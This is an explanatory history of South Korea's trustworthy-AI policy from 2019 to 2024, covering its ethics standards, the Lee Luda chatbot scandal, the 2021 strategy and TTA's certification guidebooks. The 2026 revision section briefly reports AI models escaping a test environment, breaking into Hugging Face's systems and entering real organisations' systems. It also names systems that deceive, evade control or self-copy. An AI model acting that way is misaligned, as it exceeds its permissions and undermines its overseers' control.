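# Korea's trustworthy AI policy before its AI Safety Institute, 2019 to 2024

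## The 2019 national strategy and the 2020 ethics standards

The Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI), a South Korean public body that evaluates and works to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence, opened on 27 November 2024. By then the government had run a policy on "trustworthy AI" for five years, so other bodies were already writing norms, checklists and tests.

Four organisations matter most in what follows. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) leads AI policy and coordinates the national strategies. The Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a government policy institute, worked with the ministry on the ethics standards and a self-checklist for applying them. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) sets technical standards and tests and certifies products. It also wrote guidebooks for AI developers and runs a voluntary certification scheme. The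 Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) is the government-funded laboratory that houses Korea's AI Safety Institute.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul by four games to one. That December a group of ministries published a master plan for an "intelligent information society", whose main tasks included an ethical and legal framework for the new technologies, as Park, Cho and Lim recount in *A Tough Balancing Act* (2024), a history of Korean AI governance. The first result was a set of ethics guidelines that MSIT, the National Information Society Agency and the Information Culture Forum issued in 2018. The guidelines had four principles, known by their initials as PACT: publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. Developers, providers and users were all supposed to apply them.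 Park and colleagues count these as Korea's first official ethics principles for AI, and their content later went into a statute on "intelligent informatisation". But these texts still treated AI as only one technology among several, and the ministries' reports of 2018 and early 2019 dealt mostly with promoting its growth.

### A strategy for growth, with three pages on ethics

On 28 October 2019, before the national strategy was published, President Moon Jae-in promised a conference of AI developers that he would move to a "negative" system of regulation, in which everything is allowed unless the law forbids it, under the principle "approve first, regulate later". The Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) opens with this speech. The speech included a budget of 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI in 2020, 50% more than in 2019.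 Moon mentioned ethics near the end, in the same sentence as the job market.

The cabinet finalised the strategy on 17 December. It has three areas: an AI "ecosystem" of data, chips, start-ups and law; the use of AI across industry and government; and "people-centered AI". These areas are divided into nine strategies and 100 tasks, each with a ministry in charge. The headline goal for 2030 was an economic gain of up to 455 trillion won (close to $400 billion at the time), a figure the government took from McKinsey and KISDI. The government also aimed to raise Korean AI technology from 82% to 95% of the American level, and to move the country's regulatory environment from 26th place into the world's top five.

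Ethics was the last of the nine strategies. Section 3-2, "Preventing Dysfunction and Establishing AI Ethics", takes up three of the document's 56 pages and contains four of its 100 tasks. The other nine tasks in the "people-centered" area are about unemployment insurance, retraining and the like. The first of the section's four tasks was to use AI for better cybersecurity. The second was to develop technology against "dysfunctions" such as deepfakes and have the ministries cooperate on them. The third, the only one mainly about AI ethics in the ordinary sense, was to write a code of AI ethics and a curriculum for teaching it. The fourth, assigned to the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, was to build up support for policies that protect users.

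The numerical target was for Korea to rise from 15th in the International Telecommunication Union's Global Cybersecurity Index to the top ten by 2022 and the top five by 2030. The overview page gives the top three instead, and the discrepancy seems never to have been resolved. A country could reach any of these ranks without making its AI systems fairer or easier to explain.

In the strategy's section on dysfunction, the ministries planned a quality management system, starting in 2020, to verify the reliability and safety of AI products and services as they spread. This was an early plan for testing AI in general. The strategy's other testing plans were for particular places or products: a demonstration centre in the planned AI cluster at Gwangju was to evaluate reliability and performance, and the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety was to set up expert review of AI medical devices. The plan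 for the general system included no test method or responsible body, and the system is not a separate task in the annex, which lists all 100 tasks with their ministries. TTA's certification scheme later did something similar, though the strategy had not assigned this work to TTA.

Some of the imbalance probably stems from who took part in the consultations. From June 2019, MSIT consulted about 150 people from the private sector in thirteen rounds. The annex on these meetings lists Samsung, LG, Hyundai, Naver, Kakao and two telecoms companies, as well as academics, start-ups and government agencies including ETRI, but no consumer groups or civic organisations.

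The strategy called for a Korean code of ethics by 2020, consistent with international norms that Korea had helped to write. In May 2019 the OECD had adopted a Recommendation on AI with five principles: inclusive growth and sustainable development; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Korea chaired the group of more than fifty experts who drafted them. Park and colleagues find little friction between this role and Korea's approach of "approve first, regulate later", because the international texts relied on voluntary compliance and so put little pressure on Korea to change course. Korean delegates even used the meetings to voice doubts about binding the industry early to guard against risks that some thought ill-defined.

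### The Ethics Standards of December 2020

An expert group began drafting in April 2020. It compared existing principles from Korea and abroad and took advice from academics, companies and civic groups. MSIT and KISDI published the draft on 27 November, as Jo reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines*, and held a public hearing on 7 December. On 23 December they presented the final text to the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which the strategy had turned into the government's main committee on AI. Ordinary citizens first saw a draft less than four weeks before this presentation, although Park and colleagues describe a year of collecting opinions from stakeholders.

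Daum News' *Bureaucracy weighs in on AI, gives it a to-do list* introduced the draft as the government's first AI ethics standard. It was the first only if one excludes PACT and the seven principles that the Korea Communications Commission had issued with KISDI in November 2019. Shin & Kim's *Korean Government Announces Guidelines to Promote Ethical AI Development* (2019), a law firm's note, describes those principles, too, as rules for all members of society. In 2020, for the first time, all the ministries supported a single text.

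The Ethics Standards put "humanity" at the top as the highest value. Three principles follow from it. Human dignity means that AI must not harm people's lives or their mental and physical health. The public good of society means, among other things, that vulnerable groups have access to AI and that it raises general welfare. The third has the awkward English name "purposiveness of technology": AI is a tool for human life, people should develop it as one, and the process of development should itself be ethical. Then come ten requirements for the whole life of a system, which Han lists in *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions*:

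- human rights: no infringement of people's rights and freedoms
- privacy: as little misuse of personal information as possible
- diversity: as little bias and discrimination as possible by gender, age, region or race
- non-infringement: no use of AI for purposes that directly harm people
- publicness: use for the common benefit as well as for private ends
- solidarity: regard for relations between groups and for future generations
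- data management: use of data for its stated purpose, with checks on quality and bias
- accountability: a clear division of responsibility among designers, developers, service providers and users
- safety: a way for users to control the system when errors or infringements occur
- transparency: explanation to a degree that suits the use, and notice that AI is at work

MSIT's press release, 과기정통부 (2020), addresses the standards to government and public bodies, companies and users. The standards have no legal force, and their stated aim includes "creating a self-regulatory environment in the industrial and economic sectors", without constraining research or industrial growth or unfairly burdening companies that pursue legitimate profit. Shin & Kim's *과학기술정보통신부 국가 인공지능 윤리기준 발표* (2020), a note to clients on the draft, still advised businesses to pay attention because the draft set the direction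 for national AI development. To implement the standards, MSIT planned checklists for developers, suppliers and users, and courses in AI ethics.

Park and colleagues judge the content of the standards "relatively conventional" because the principles and requirements followed what public and private bodies around the world had already published. The entry *HUMAN-CENTERED NATIONAL GUIDELINES FOR AI ETHICS* in the OECD's database of national policies is consistent with this, marking four of the OECD's five principles as covered. Park and colleagues found it unusual that a document on ethics openly promoted an industry, which most such texts leave to a ministry's industrial plan. In Korea this was a primary goal of the standards, and they see it as part of a "promote-first, regulate-later" approach that has continued in Korean AI policy since.

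The government's reason was a fear, held since before 2019, that early, interventionist rules would stifle innovation in a field where Korea was trying to catch up. Whether rules do that is disputed. They raise costs and may deter founders, but they can also give buyers a reason to trust a product, and Park and colleagues think the answer depends on a country's history, economy and politics. The Consumers Union of Korea offered a rival view in November 2020, when it published its own bill of rights for the age of AI, with eight principles. Seven of them have close counterparts in the government's list, which has no equivalent of the eighth, relief for people who suffer damage.

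The government also planned legal changes. On 24 December, one day after the standards, 관계부처 합동 ("relevant ministries, jointly") published *인공지능 법·제도·규제 정비 로드맵* (2020), a roadmap of 30 tasks for AI law and regulation. The ministries named unfair data and algorithms, widening social gaps and sudden changes in employment as dangers to prepare for, and cited gender bias in an Amazon hiring system. This followed the order Moon had announced, with voluntary norms first and statutes where they proved necessary. Within weeks, a public scandal over the chatbot Lee Luda put this approach under strain.

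### The revision of 2026

The standards stood unchanged for more than five years. On 28 May 2026, MSIT and KISDI published a draft of new "AI ethics principles" to replace them. A nine-member advisory committee and an eight-member drafting group, which had met since December, prepared the draft. One reason for the change was that Article 27 of the AI Basic Act, the framework law in force since January 2026, provides for such principles. Another was that ministries and agencies had each written their own guidelines, and it was no longer clear how these related to one another, Digital Today reported. Financial News' *Government Establishes Six Principles of AI Ethics for the Public Sector* (2025) describes a recent example from the interior ministry.

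The revision was mainly a response to changes in technology. Money Today (2026) reported that it was meant to take account of generative AI in everyday use, AI agents and "physical AI" such as robots. Slides by Korea AISI (2025) show how concerns had shifted, from fairness, responsibility and safety in systems that classify and judge; to plagiarism and telling real from fake with generative systems; to whether humans will still be able to control general-purpose AI. The ten requirements of 2020 mostly address the first group of concerns. By August 2026, the concern about control was no longer hypothetical. The government's presentation of the principles, summarised for Korean developers in PyTorchKR's *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026), cites OpenAI models that escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also cites Anthropic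 models that entered real organisations' systems after mistaking them for test targets.

The government discussed a second draft of its AI ethics principles at a public debate on 14 August. Ministers approved the final version on 21 August, and MSIT announced it three days later. By then the government had collected 153 opinions from industry, civil society, academics and the public, according to Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026).

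| | Ethics Standards, December 2020 | First draft, May 2026 | Final principles, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top level | Human dignity; public good of society; purposiveness of technology | Human dignity; common good of society; trustworthiness of technology | Human dignity; common good of society; sustainability of humanity |
| Second level | Human rights; privacy; diversity; non-infringement; publicness; solidarity; data management; accountability; safety; transparency | Human autonomy; privacy; fairness and inclusiveness; sustainability; safety; transparency | Human-centredness; privacy; fairness and inclusiveness; accountability; safety; reliability; transparency |

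The larger changes are in the official text, 관계부처 합동's *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), and don't show in the headings. The 2020 standards treated AI as a tool, and safety meant that a user could control it when something went wrong. The ministries now write that AI has gone beyond a tool that follows instructions and that people can hardly supervise its every step. They ask providers to define what a system may do and to keep a means of limiting or stopping it. The explanation of the safety principle covers cyberattacks, biological risks, and systems that deceive people, evade control or copy themselves. Reliability is now a separate principle, under which systems should meet a minimum level of performance and stay within their purpose and permissions. The Korean word for it, *sinroeseong*, is also used for the whole policy of "trustworthy" AI, but here it is only one of seven principles.

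Accountability was one of the ten requirements in 2020, had no heading in the May draft, and returned in August after 116 written comments, as 최 reported in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점* (2026). It now includes effective redress for people who suffer harm, which the Consumers Union had wanted in 2020. By PyTorchKR's count, the final text sets out 126 separate roles under the twenty sentences of the principles: 41 for providers, 36 for users, and 49 for government and society.

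The principles still rely on self-regulation. They are voluntary and do not replace any law, and the ministries say the explanations should not be read as creating new duties. But the preface omits the earlier passage about sparing industry constraints and unfair burdens. With the AI Basic Act in place, the government no longer needed the ethics text to state its position on regulation.

The principles immediately drew the old complaint that they are not binding. "There are no sanctions for not following them," Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre on AI policy at Gachon University, says in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026). Choi expects any effect to come from codes for particular industries and services. An unnamed industry official told Lee that companies have to do these things anyway. At the debate on the second draft, civic groups had asked for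 protection of basic rights and procedures for redress, and companies had asked for guides concrete enough to use, as 김 (2026) reported in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개…업계 "권리 보호·기업 지침 보강해야"*. MSIT plans a guide with worked cases, self-checklists by sector and teaching materials, much the same as it announced in December 2020. On 7 September, without waiting for the guide, the National Research Foundation, which funds academic research, proclaimed seven principles of its own for using AI in managing research. These draw on the national principles, according to *NRF, 연구관리 행정 업무에 적용할 7개 AI 윤리원칙 제시* (박, 2026).

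## The Lee Luda chatbot and the 2021 trustworthy AI strategy

The Seoul start-up ScatterLab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger on 22 December 2020, one day before the government presented its Ethics Standards. ScatterLab's backers included SoftBank and the games company NCSoft. About 750,000 people tried the chatbot, over 80% of them teenagers according to The Korea Times (2021). ScatterLab took it offline on 11 January 2021.

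The Diplomat's *Chatbot Gone Awry Starts Conversations About AI Ethics in South Korea* (2021) reports that Lee Luda was suspended 20 days after its launch. PinkNews' *AI chatbot Lee Luda pulled after it started 'really hating' lesbians* (2021) puts the launch a day later. The government later wrote that the service had stopped after about a month, which is longer than either launch date allows.

### How the chatbot worked

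Luda was a retrieval chatbot, so it replied with stored sentences instead of composing its own. Park and colleagues explain that a language model based on BERT, Google's model for analysing text, matched the user's message to a reply in a database. Real people had typed all of these replies on KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging app. ScatterLab had them because it also ran two other apps, Text At and Science of Love, the second of which analysed a couple's messages to give dating advice.

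The privacy commission's investigation found that ScatterLab had trained the model on 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 users, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Press reports gave figures from 10 billion to 100 billion. ScatterLab did not delete or encrypt names, phone numbers or addresses in the messages before training. Another 100 million messages, all from women in their twenties, made up the database of replies.

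This design explains much of what went wrong. Asked about lesbians, Luda replied "they give me the creeps, and it's repulsive", and other screenshots showed contempt for black people. Luda was also accused of bigotry towards disabled people and the #MeToo movement, according to an AFP report in the South China Morning Post. The Diplomat attributed the hate speech largely to users who had trained the chatbot to produce it, and members of some online forums did try to make it obey sexual commands. But this training is probably only part of the explanation, since users could influence which sentence Luda chose but had not written the database it chose from. ScatterLab had tried to block certain words and phrases, but a sentence can be contemptuous without containing any of them. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* reports that the company admitted such a filter could not stop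 every inappropriate conversation.

The replies also included people's names, addresses and bank account numbers. Users of Science of Love complained that they had not known their private conversations would end up in a chatbot, and some prepared to sue.

### The privacy commission's decision

The Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's data protection authority, opened an investigation on 12 January 2021 and decided the case on 28 April. It ordered ScatterLab to pay 103.3 million won (about $93,000), its first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) breaks this down into a penalty surcharge of 55.5 million won and administrative fines of 47.8 million won. The total was about 2% of the 5 billion won SoftBank had invested in the company.

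Most of the decision concerned consent. The two apps' privacy policies mentioned "new service development" as a purpose, and ScatterLab treated logging in as agreement. The commission held that users could not have foreseen Luda from those words. Kyuhong Park, a partner at Shin & Kim who wrote a case note on the decision, adds that one could not assume users had agreed to a new service that might reveal their conversations to other people.

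ScatterLab might instead have relied on the Personal Information Protection Act, which since 2020 has let companies use pseudonymised data without consent for scientific research. Pseudonymised data no longer identify a person unless someone combines them with further information. Park and colleagues recount that ScatterLab did not qualify, because it had not done enough to disguise the people in the messages and because sending whole sentences from private chats to strangers was not research.

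Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* lists the eight violations the commission found. Several had more to do with careless record-keeping than with AI. ScatterLab had collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, handled information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and kept the data of users who had left. Another violation was posting its models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences that still contained 22 first names and 34 place names.

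The commission enforces data law, so none of the eight violations concerned the insults about lesbians and disabled people that had made Luda notorious.

The commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that the experts had disagreed even about the data and that the debate had been unusually intense. Kyuhong Park expected the decision to burden any company that needs large amounts of text for training. Finding and removing every personal detail in free-form conversation is very hard, and a company can't easily tell how much removal is enough. The case note ends with a call for legislation.

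On 31 May the commission published a self-checklist for AI developers and operators, with 16 items and 54 checks, which turned much of the reasoning from the Luda case into instructions. A consent form should name the data and the purpose, such as training the chatbot algorithm of a particular service. Under the checklist, developing a model can count as scientific research, but running a service hardly can. Companies using chat data should disguise revealing details in the conversation as well as the speaker's identity. They may usually use a service's data to improve that service without asking for consent again. The commission marked which items were legal duties and which were recommendations.

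ScatterLab scrapped the first model and returned in October 2022 with Luda 2.0, which generates its sentences word by word. In the meantime, the company published ethics principles and added a system to detect abusive conversations. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* records a judgment in the users' lawsuit by the Seoul Eastern District Court on 12 June 2025 and lists the case as under appeal.

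In January 2025 the commission went further than it had in 2021 and ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to erase a model built on data from the Korean service Kakao Pay. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats this order as the follow-up to the Luda case. Parliament loosened the rules on 20 August 2026, when it passed an amendment that gives developers a lawful basis for using personal data in AI "in the public interest". Developers need the commission's approval and must take extra precautions, according to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026).

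### What the ministries meant by trustworthiness

On 13 May 2021, fifteen days after the privacy decision, the ministries, led by MSIT, issued a joint strategy for realising trustworthy AI. Luda is the ministries' first example of what can go wrong, followed by a fake video of Barack Obama and a deliberately "psychopathic" AI from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The ministries also had other reasons to act. The consultancy Oxford Insights ranked Korea 7th of 194 countries for government readiness for AI, but only 21st of 34 for responsible use. In a Seoul survey of 456 citizens, 55 said they would let AI make a personally important decision. In April, the European Commission had proposed its AI Act, which included binding duties for high-risk systems.

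The Ethics Standards had told everyone what AI should be like. Trustworthiness was supposed to be the means of putting them into practice, and the ministries defined it as a standard of value for resolving the risks and technical limits of AI and preventing side effects as its use spreads. They gave it five main elements:

- safety: the system's actions do not harm people or the environment
- explainability: people can understand the grounds for a result, or can at least analyse how it came about when something goes wrong
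- transparency: users can know about and check how the system works and what it consists of
- robustness: the system keeps its intended performance under outside interference and in extreme conditions
- fairness: the system does not reach conclusions that discriminate against particular groups

The five core elements do not include privacy, which appears only in a note under the list, along with sustainability, as an element that others also discuss as core. Two weeks earlier, the state had been able to punish ScatterLab only for privacy violations. The omission mattered less because the ministries also wanted developers to follow the privacy commission's checklist.

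The definition is also meant to make the public more willing to accept AI. This fits the 2019 growth strategy, but a company could win acceptance through advertising as well as through safer systems. The tests that would show whether a product deserved trust were therefore important.

The strategy had three parts and ten tasks, most of them with a timetable running to 2025.

| Part | Tasks |
|---|---|
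| Conditions for building trustworthy AI | 1. guidebook, verification and certification; 2. support for companies; 3. basic research |
| Foundations for using AI safely | 4. reliable training data; 5. rules for high-risk AI; 6. social impact assessment; 7. legal reform |
| Ethical awareness in society | 8. ethics education; 9. checklists for developers, providers and users; 10. a public forum and online platform |

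### From guidebook to certificate

The first task was to create a series of steps covering a product from design to launch, beginning with a guidebook for developers. The guidebook would derive properties from principles such as those of the Ethics Standards and the OECD, and turn each property into technical requirements. For safety, a developer would have to define the range of safe outputs, restrict the training data accordingly, and build in a fallback for wrong judgements. Versions for fields such as medicine and manufacturing would follow the general guidebook.

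The next step was verification, in which the company or an outside body would check whether and how well a product met the guidebook's requirements. The ministries suggested two methods. In a randomised test, the examiner feeds the system arbitrary combinations of data to see whether what it has learned holds in general. A corner-case test uses rare but dangerous scenarios.

The requirements were to vary with a product's purpose and with how severe and how frequent its failures might be. To illustrate this, the ministries listed five checks for safety and marked those that a chatbot, as a low-risk product, and a self-driving car, as a high-risk one, would need:

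| Safety check | Chatbot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| More than one source for input data | no | yes |
| A mechanism for comparing input data | no | yes |
| Exclusion of abnormal data from training | yes | yes |
| Real-time comparison with normal scenarios | no | yes |
| Real-time learning and risk avoidance in unforeseen scenarios | no | yes |

A car that misreads the road can kill someone, so the difference is reasonable as far as physical safety goes. The check left for the chatbot is also relevant to ScatterLab's problem, which began with its data. But "low-risk" was an odd label for a chatbot after January 2021. The example also covers only one of the five elements. Whether Luda would have passed depends on fairness checks that the ministries had not yet drawn up.

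A product that passed verification could receive a certificate of trustworthiness. The ministries chose a voluntary scheme run by industry associations, in which a council of manufacturers and service companies would set the detailed requirements. They reasoned that the market was at an early stage, products differed greatly, and companies were already regulating themselves. As evidence of self-regulation, they cited the principles of Kakao and Naver and those being drafted at Samsung and at NCSoft, which had a stake in ScatterLab.

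Certification was to start with smart speakers and chatbots, because many people used them and the ministries expected them to raise ethical problems. The product with the fewest safety checks in the example would therefore be among the first certified. For fields in which AI could seriously affect life and health, such as medicine and transport, the ministries promised only to consider a state-run certification scheme, taking into account policy in other countries, the state of Korean industry and the rules for high-risk AI.

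To encourage companies to volunteer for certification, the ministries considered giving certified products priority in public purchasing, direct contracts with the state and help with exports. Companies could also publish information about their investment, certificates and trained staff through a voluntary disclosure scheme. For small firms, the government planned an online platform combining training data, computing power and verification, and considered vouchers to pay for advice.

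The third task was research. For 2022 to 2026, the government set aside 45 billion won for explainability and 20 billion for fairness. The explainability project was to produce a component that would generate expert-level reports and that engineers could add to a system not designed to explain its outputs. The fairness project was to build systems that find and correct their own biases when the rules change, as a company's hiring criteria do from year to year. A third project, on resisting attacks that combine sound, images and location data, was still being planned and had no budget.

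The 65 billion won was more than twice the 29.5 billion for the research projects then under way. By the ministries' figures, it also exceeded the 44.3 billion for the EU's comparable programme, but was little more than a third of what DARPA, the American military research agency, was spending on transparent, robust and safe AI.

### High-risk AI and the law

The second part of the strategy came closest to regulation. The government would define a category of high-risk AI and require providers to tell users, before a service began, that it used such a system. The ministries had not yet defined the category, but they pointed to the eight areas in the European proposal, which include hiring, credit scoring and border control. They also planned research and consultation.

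Telling patients or job applicants that a high-risk AI system is in use helps them only if they can act on it. The ministries listed three rights that might follow: to refuse the service, to have the result explained, and to object to it. They deferred all three for "mid- to long-term" review so that they could first study foreign law, the effect on industry and technical feasibility. Yet in January 2021 the government had published a draft amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act that would have given the same rights to people subject to fully automated decisions, so it was ready to legislate for decisions based on personal data while deferring these rights for high-risk AI in general.

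The social impact assessment already had a legal basis in Article 56 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatisation, which allows but does not require the government to examine how influential AI services affect society. The ministries wanted to do this regularly, first for public services such as intelligent transport and automated administration, then for private ones. Assessors would grade a service's influence, perhaps on a four-step scale, and recommend technical or managerial changes. Canada, which the ministries used as a comparison, requires government bodies to complete such an assessment before they introduce an automated decision system.

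One of the four legal reforms, all from the December 2020 roadmap, could have gone further than any of this. Article 21 of the same framework act already required businesses whose AI closely affects people's lives and physical safety to meet technical standards set by the minister of science. The government had not issued these standards because it thought the industry too immature, so businesses had nothing to comply with. MSIT now planned to write them in 2022. The other three reforms were guidelines for companies to supervise their own algorithms, rules against the manipulation of algorithms by online platforms, and criteria for disclosing an algorithm without revealing trade secrets.

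### Who was to do the work

An organisation chart at the end of the strategy shows how the work was divided under MSIT. KISDI was to handle ethics, including the checklists and support for teaching. The Software Policy and Research Institute was to survey policy and industry. The National Information Society Agency was to define high-risk AI and support legal reform. The Institute of Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation, which manages public research funds, was to run the research programme. TTA and a trade body, the Intelligent Information Industry Association, were to handle the framework for building trustworthy AI and the voluntary certification.

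The chart leaves room for other bodies but does not list ETRI, which later housed the AI Safety Institute. The ministries treated trustworthiness mainly as a matter of standards and product testing, which was TTA's area of work. Their research projects addressed some technical weaknesses of AI models, but no organisation was responsible for studying what the most advanced models might be able to do.

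### The case for binding law

In the same month, 120 civic groups issued a joint declaration calling on the government and the National Assembly to adopt AI policies and laws that would guarantee human rights, safety and democracy, according to Park and colleagues. Groups including Lawyers for a Democratic Society and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy had made a similar demand on 13 January, two days after Luda's withdrawal. In a statement quoted by Asia Economy, they argued that ethical conduct should not depend on companies' goodwill and that society needed "realistic and clear legal norms" to control AI.

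The ministries wanted legislation only to the extent that it did not impair private initiative, and only after careful study of technology, markets and foreign laws. They thought uncertainty about the rules was slowing the spread of AI. A premature statute could have added to that uncertainty, particularly while the European proposal was only a few weeks old and its final form was unknown.

The Luda affair does not settle the dispute. It was not a fair test of the Ethics Standards, which came out a day after the chatbot launched. Still, the sanction came from a binding statute, and that statute did not cover the abusive replies. The ministries also weakened their own case by observing that small firms lack the staff and money to write and follow ethical principles. Their example was ScatterLab, even though it had funding from SoftBank. They concluded that such firms needed education and checklists.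 One could equally conclude that voluntary norms suit Kakao and Samsung but leave out the companies most likely to need them.

Respondents to the Seoul survey, which the ministries reproduced, generally thought that AI needed government regulation to develop safely and that regulation did not hold the technology back.

Park and colleagues conclude that the scandal led the government to put more weight on trustworthy AI while still preferring flexible self-regulation. Until the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, companies could ignore the guidebook and forgo certification without breaking any rule of the trustworthy AI policy.

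## TTA's guidebooks and certification, 2021 to 2024

On 23 November 2021, six months after the trustworthy AI strategy, MSIT, KISDI and TTA held a public seminar in Seoul on the first drafts produced under the strategy. Jo's *Public Seminar Held on Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Reliability* lists three: KISDI's ethics self-checklist for people who plan and manage AI products, TTA's development guidebook for engineers and researchers, and an outline for teaching AI ethics in schools.

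KISDI's self-checklist turned the three principles and ten requirements of the Ethics Standards into questions that a planning team could answer on its own. TTA left out privacy and five other requirements, and kept the four that it thought engineers could act on: respect for diversity, accountability, safety and transparency.

TTA argued that a second document was needed because principles were too abstract to build from. Developers who agree that AI should be fair still have to decide which columns of a dataset to leave out, and neither the Ethics Standards nor the OECD's principles help with that. Large companies can pay people to work it out, but TTA thought that research staff in small firms, short of money and colleagues, could not easily devise their own requirements and tests. It wanted to give them a list they could use as it stood. The entry for the guidebook, *Guidelines for Development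 of Trustworthy AI*, in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools gives a similar reason, and says that planners, project leaders, professors and policymakers helped to check that the items were practical.

### From guidebook to industry standard

By Shin & Kim's count, TTA published three guidebooks in 2022 and three more in 2023, with separate editions for different sectors. The general edition grew from 14 requirements and 59 check items in 2022 to 15 requirements and 67 check items in 2023. TTA added requirements on AI governance and test planning, and dropped a separate requirement to show how confident a model was in its outputs.

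After ChatGPT had changed the discussion about AI, MSIT announced a plan for AI ethics and trustworthiness at a meeting with companies in Seoul on 25 October 2023. The plan is separate from the strategy of May 2021, though the OECD's policy database lists it under a similar English title, *Strategy to Realize Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The non-binding plan aims to support companies' voluntary commitments, build technical and institutional foundations, and make the public more aware of responsible AI.

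Daum News' *Gov't to enhance AI trustworthiness with watermarking* (2023) reports that private bodies would start voluntary verification and certification in November, followed by a pilot for companies developing high-risk AI by December. MSIT promised sector guidelines for generative AI, explanatory documents on high-risk AI in early 2024, and 22 billion won ($16.2 million) for generative AI technology from 2022 to 2027. It would recommend watermarks on AI-generated content and later consider compulsory labels, after hearing from industry.

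On 6 December 2023, MSIT and TTA turned the guidebook's requirements into Korea's first industry standard for AI trustworthiness, "Requirements to enhancing trustworthiness for AI systems". An industry standard comes from an association and is distinct from a national or international standard. TTA aligned the standard's concepts and terms with three documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, on trustworthiness, risk management and terminology.

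The standard labels all 15 requirements "mandatory", although no company had to adopt it. According to Shin & Kim, TTA chose this label with the high-risk areas of an AI bill then before the National Assembly in mind. Under the same bill, MSIT would have supported verification and certification, so TTA was in effect preparing a text that a future law could use.

The standard lists twelve attributes of a trustworthy system, including privacy, and describes a life cycle that runs from the first idea to the system's retirement. Yet none of its 15 requirements is specifically about privacy or retirement. TTA also left out performance evaluation, which it treated as part of ordinary software engineering, although poor performance is harder to separate from untrustworthiness in a machine-learning system than in conventional software.

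### The 67 items

The 2023 general edition follows the order in which a team would build a system. The US standards agency, NIST (2024), has published all the edition's items in English.

| Stage | Requirements | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | 1. risk management; 2. AI governance; 3. test plan | 11 |
| Data | 4. information about the data; 5. abnormal data; 6. bias in training data | 19 |
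| Model | 7. open-source libraries; 8. bias in the model; 9. attacks on the model; 10. explanation of the model and its results | 12 |
| System | 11. bias in code and interface; 12. safe mode and alerts; 13. explanations that users understand | 14 |
| Operation | 14. traceability and change history; 15. scope of the service and notice that users are dealing with AI | 11 |

Requirement 6 has ten items, the most of any requirement, and is a fair example of the method. The developer first looks at how people and equipment may have skewed the data, for instance because every photograph came from the same camera. The developer then analyses which "protected attributes", traits such as gender, race or disability that can lead to discrimination, are in the data. The next steps are to reduce the influence of features that may cause bias and to check that this has not removed too much. Four items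 deal with the labelling and sampling of the data, including "Have you made an effort to recruit diverse data labelers?"

Fourteen of the 67 items are about bias, if one adds requirements 8 and 11. Only four are mainly about security against attack.

Some questions have a definite answer, such as whether a system keeps logs of its decisions. But almost any company could say that it had "made an effort", and the items contain no pass marks. Item 08-1b, for example, requires the developer to choose and manage quantitative indicators of bias but doesn't specify an acceptable value. The items were left open because one list had to serve both hiring tools and medical scanners. An outsider can therefore learn little from a company's yes answers about how its product behaves.

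The 2021 strategy had also promised requirements that varied with how dangerous the product was, but the general edition has a single list. When MSIT and TTA announced the industry standard, they still described risk-based items for particular sectors as future work.

### Lee Luda as a test case

TTA used the affair over Lee Luda, ScatterLab's chatbot, in the first edition of its guidebook as an example of what goes wrong when developers neglect their data. The chatbot is therefore a reasonable case to check against the 2023 list.

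Several items should have led ScatterLab to the chatbot's insults. Item 08-1b would have required it to measure something, such as the share of replies that demeaned a minority. Item 12-1a would have required a policy for exceptional situations, which include "social issues" as well as attacks, and item 12-2a would have required a process for reporting prejudice and discrimination. If ScatterLab had checked honestly, it could have found the problem before users posted screenshots of it.

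The items on data would probably have helped less. ScatterLab had deliberately chosen replies by young women to suit the character, so balancing the sample would have worked against that aim. Outlier detection would not have helped much either, because a contemptuous remark may be statistically ordinary in a chat between friends.

Luda also gave out personal details, and no item specifically covers personal information in training data or in a system's answers. Requirement 1 is broad enough to cover it, because it requires developers to identify the system's risks and their wider effects, and TTA's first edition mentioned personal information among those risks. But the requirement helps only developers who already have privacy in mind.

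None of the 67 items is about consent. The closest is 04-2a, "Is the dataset provided by a trustworthy provenance?" ScatterLab could honestly have answered yes, since it had collected the messages through its own apps.

The Personal Information Protection Act and the privacy commission's self-checklist of May 2021 covered consent. TTA had studied this checklist while writing the first edition, and it cut or shortened material that duplicated other documents, so it may well have left consent out deliberately. TTA had wanted to spare small firms extra work, but they now needed the commission's checklist as well as the guidebook, and KISDI's checklist too if they wanted to cover all ten requirements of the Ethics Standards.

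### The comparison with NIST's framework

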